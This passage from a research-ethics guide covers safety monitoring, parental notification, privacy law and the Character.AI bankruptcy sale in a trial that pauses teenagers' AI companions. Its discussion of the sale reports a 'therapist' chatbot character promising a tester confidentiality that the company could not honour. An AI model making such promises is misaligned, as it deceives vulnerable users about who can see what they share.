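> If a clinician confirms suicidal thoughts or a serious decline in someone in arm B or C, staff offer to restore the usual companion that day, unless the clinician thinks the companion is contributing to the danger. The participant continues to receive support whether or not they stay in the study. If arm B or C has four more participants with a serious event than arm A, the researchers suspend that arm at once. A serious event is a suicide attempt, self-harm that needs medical treatment, an emergency or hospital visit for mental health, or a suicide plan that a clinician has confirmed. The researchers restore the usual companion to everyone in the suspended arm and assign nobody else to it until the monitors have met. After any death or suicide attempt in the trial, the monitors meet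 within two working days to consider whether the study contributed. Until they have done so, no new participant enrols and no new pause or change to a companion begins, but safety calls and follow-up continue for everyone.

The margin of four is a compromise between suspending the pause needlessly and missing real harm. The arms are the same size, so if the pause has no effect, each participant with a serious event is equally likely to be in arm A or arm C. In that case, by the time ten people in the two arms have had a serious event, there is a 23% chance that arm C will at some point have been four ahead. If the pause triples the risk, the chance is 81%. A margin of five would reduce the chance of a false suspension to 11%, but would also reduce the chance of detecting a tripled risk to 63%. A fairly high rate of false suspensions is tolerable because a suspension gives people their companions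 back and leads to a meeting.

The count should include only events that staff learn about in the same way in every arm, such as through questionnaires, weekly calls and reports from families. People in arm C don't chat with their companions for two weeks, so if the team also counted warnings from chats, it would find more events in arms A and B simply because it had more chats to read.

### When staff must tell someone

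Texas and New Jersey require everyone to report suspected child abuse or neglect. Other states list the professions that must report, and the list may include a psychologist but not the computer scientist who runs the chatbot. Oregon's Public Health Division requires researchers to notify the authorities of abuse, neglect or imminent harm, even if a minor disclosed it in confidence, and to warn of this in every consent form for a study with children. Its policy counts all state employees as having a legal duty to report.

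A trial that recruits across the country has to follow many versions of mandatory reporting law. The simplest solution is to treat everyone on the team as a mandatory reporter and have one trained person make the reports. That person should not phone a parent before making a report if the parent may be the abuser.

Child-abuse laws generally don't require anyone to report suicidal thoughts unless abuse or neglect is involved, so the research team has to set its own rule for reporting them and explain it in the assent form. A funder may ask to see the rule, as OpenAI does for its teen grants.

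The case for telling parents is strong when the danger is real. A parent can lock away medicines or a gun, sit with the child overnight and arrange treatment, none of which a researcher on the phone can do. Parents who permitted the study would also be justifiably angry to learn later that staff had known about the danger and not told them.

The argument against telling parents is that teenagers who expect staff to do so may say nothing. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues cite survey figures in which 24 of 300 minors would disclose suicidal thoughts under a promise of confidentiality, but only 3 would if researchers told their parents. No threshold in the earlier table makes as much difference. However, the team can't honestly promise complete confidentiality, and it isn't clear how many teenagers would speak up under a promise with stated exceptions.

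A reasonable rule is that parents do not see their teenager's answers or chats, and hear from staff only when a clinician has confirmed a serious risk. The clinician tells the teenager first and lets her choose whether to join the call to her parent. The parent learns what the danger is and what to do about it, but not unrelated disclosures, such as the teenager telling the chatbot she is gay. If telling the parent would put the teenager in danger, staff contact child protection services or emergency services instead.

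Parents should agree to this arrangement before the study starts. Georgia Tech's permission form for parents, *Key Information for Participatory Design of an AI Chatbot*, has the same gap about disclosures of abuse or suicide plans as the assent form described earlier, which is from the same project. It warns that the study doesn't run on a "secure" server and that hackers might see a child's responses. This warning may be left over from a template, but if it is accurate, the team should secure the server before recruiting teenage mental health patients.

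### Should anyone read the chats as they happen?

Teenagers may tell a companion chatbot things they would never put in a questionnaire. The best argument for reading chats in real time is that researchers who read such a message six weeks after collecting it may find a warning they could have acted on earlier.

Reading chats live has serious drawbacks, though. Teenagers who know that an adult is reading may stop confiding in the companion, which removes a comfort some of them rely on and changes the behaviour under study. Parents may relax because they think someone is always watching. The team would therefore need staff to read and respond around the clock for all eight weeks.

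Software can do the first reading, but simple methods such as keyword matching work badly on companion chats. Park and colleagues describe a chatbot that alerted a trusted adult whenever a young person used words such as "suicide", "dead", "kill" or "die". Such a system would repeatedly flag a teenager's vampire role-play but might miss a message like "I don't want to wake up tomorrow". A language model would probably do better because it can use context, but the team would have to test it on teenagers' chats, including role-play, before relying on it.

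In the example trial, software should probably check chats several times a day, but only those that participants have agreed to share. A clinician would then read only the flagged passages and the few messages around them, within the same 24-hour limit as for questionnaires. The researchers would read the rest later for analysis. The forms should state that nobody watches the chats continuously.

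Arm C will still have no chats during the pause, which may be the worst two weeks for its members. Their safety depends on the questionnaires and calls, so staff should call them twice a week during the pause. To keep the comparison fair, the other arms should get the extra call too.

### What chat records reveal, and who else has them

A few weeks of companion chats can reveal a person's health, sexuality, school, sleeping hours and quarrels. They also describe other people who never agreed to take part, such as a friend with an eating disorder or a mother who drinks. Removing names helps, but a phrase like "the only girl on the wrestling team" may still identify someone to people in her town.

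Researchers should collect only the chats they need, keep names in a separate encrypted file, limit the number of readers and set a date for deletion. They should exclude images from the download because a teenager may have sent the companion a sexual image of a minor, and possessing one is a crime even if it arrived in a research dataset.

The company that runs the companion has its own copy of the conversations. *Beyond Her* reduced this problem by building its own platform and storing the logs on university servers. But the characters ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, so participants' messages still passed through an outside company's systems. A university could avoid this by running a model on its own computers. That would work for new companions, but not for studying a companion that a participant is already attached to.

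A court order may also override a company's promise to delete chats. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations lasted until September.

American researchers can protect their copy of the chats with a certificate of confidentiality, which forbids them to disclose identifiable, sensitive research data in a legal proceeding unless the participant consents. If a father in a custody dispute demanded chats in which his son described the boy's mother's drinking, the researchers would have to refuse. The National Institutes of Health issues certificates automatically for relevant research it funds, and other teams can apply. Staff with a certificate can still obey child-abuse reporting laws. The certificate does not cover the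 company's copy, so the father could still try to get the chats that way.

### American and European rules on children's data

American privacy law leaves large gaps for teenagers. COPPA bars companies from keeping children's data indefinitely, but it covers only children under 13. HIPAA, the federal health privacy rule, applies to health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it normally doesn't cover a companion chatbot company or a university psychology department, even when the chats are about suicide. Some states have broader privacy laws, with different age limits and exemptions.

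The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers people of every age and gives extra protection to data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. Researchers may use such data only on specified grounds, such as explicit consent or research with suitable safeguards. They must assess the risks in advance if the processing is likely to be high-risk, as it surely is in a study of teenagers' intimate chats. If they replace names with codes but keep the key, the records are still legally personal data in their hands. Participants can ask for their data to be deleted, but researchers may refuse if deletion would seriously impair the research.

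Under the GDPR, children can consent to an online service's use of their data at 16, or as young as 13 where a country has lowered the age. This does not mean a 13-year-old can consent to a trial. An American team that monitors the behaviour of people in the EU may also have to comply with the GDPR. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million under the regulation, partly because the company had no effective way of checking users' ages.

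### Disguising public posts

Researchers who quote a teenager's public post can expose its author even if they leave out the username. Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrased posts for this reason, but paraphrasing often fails. Joseph Reagle, a communication scholar at Northeastern University, tried in 2022 to trace the sources in 22 research reports based on Reddit. He found source posts for all three reports that quoted word for word and for 11 of the 19 that reworded their quotations.

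Changing a few words of a post is not enough to disguise it, particularly now that search tools can match meaning as well as wording. Researchers should also change or drop incidental details, such as a character's name or the date of an exam, and combine several similar posts where the argument doesn't depend on one person's story. Someone who hasn't seen the originals should then try to find them. If that person succeeds, the researchers should describe the theme without an example. These changes make the evidence harder to check, so the paper should explain what the researchers altered.

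### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell all or nearly all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Oregon's Department of Justice announced that these included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (Duncan, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026). The company had ended open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025 (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*), but it still had their records.

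Character.AI users had reason to expect privacy. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a privacy policy under which the company did not sell personal information for money. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a "therapist" character that promised a tester that anything they shared would stay between the two of them. No chatbot can keep that promise, because the company stores the conversation.

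The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Its $10 million offer depended on a court order transferring the chats without further consent from users (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the sale also covered IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to flagged users. The agreement did not restrict how the buyer could use or share the data. Duncan adds that the buyer would not have had to honour deletion requests.

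The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected and asked the court to reject the terms or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. Their main argument was that state law forbids the sale. This matters because bankruptcy law lets a company sell personal data in breach of its own privacy policy if the court approves after a privacy ombudsman has had the chance to advise it, but not if someone shows that the sale would violate other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), citing North Carolina's attorney general, reports that the court ordered such an ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

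Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chat histories, but that accounts of users under 18 and their associated data would not. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, so these terms were not yet final.

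Excluding minors' accounts improves on the original offer, and the objection probably helped bring about the change. But the exclusion may not cover all chats written by children. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 has an adult account. Someone who is 18 now may have written most of her chats at 15, and the attorneys general had objected to selling chats that people wrote as minors. The announcement also doesn't specify what will happen to the records left out of the sale. Character.AI's models are part of the sale, and Jones argues that the company may have built them partly from data it had no right to use.

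A research team whose partner company went bankrupt could face the same problems. In the example trial, the contract should require the company to keep the list of participants separate from its ordinary user records and delete it when the study ends. But a bankrupt company can sometimes abandon a contract and leave the other side with only a claim for money, so the team should also not send the company any questionnaire answers, dependence scores or safety alerts.

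The company still needs to know which accounts to change in arm B and pause in arm C. Even a bare list of those accounts is sensitive, because every adult on it qualified for the trial by being emotionally dependent. The researchers should tell participants before they enrol that the company will have this list and that a future owner of the company might obtain it.
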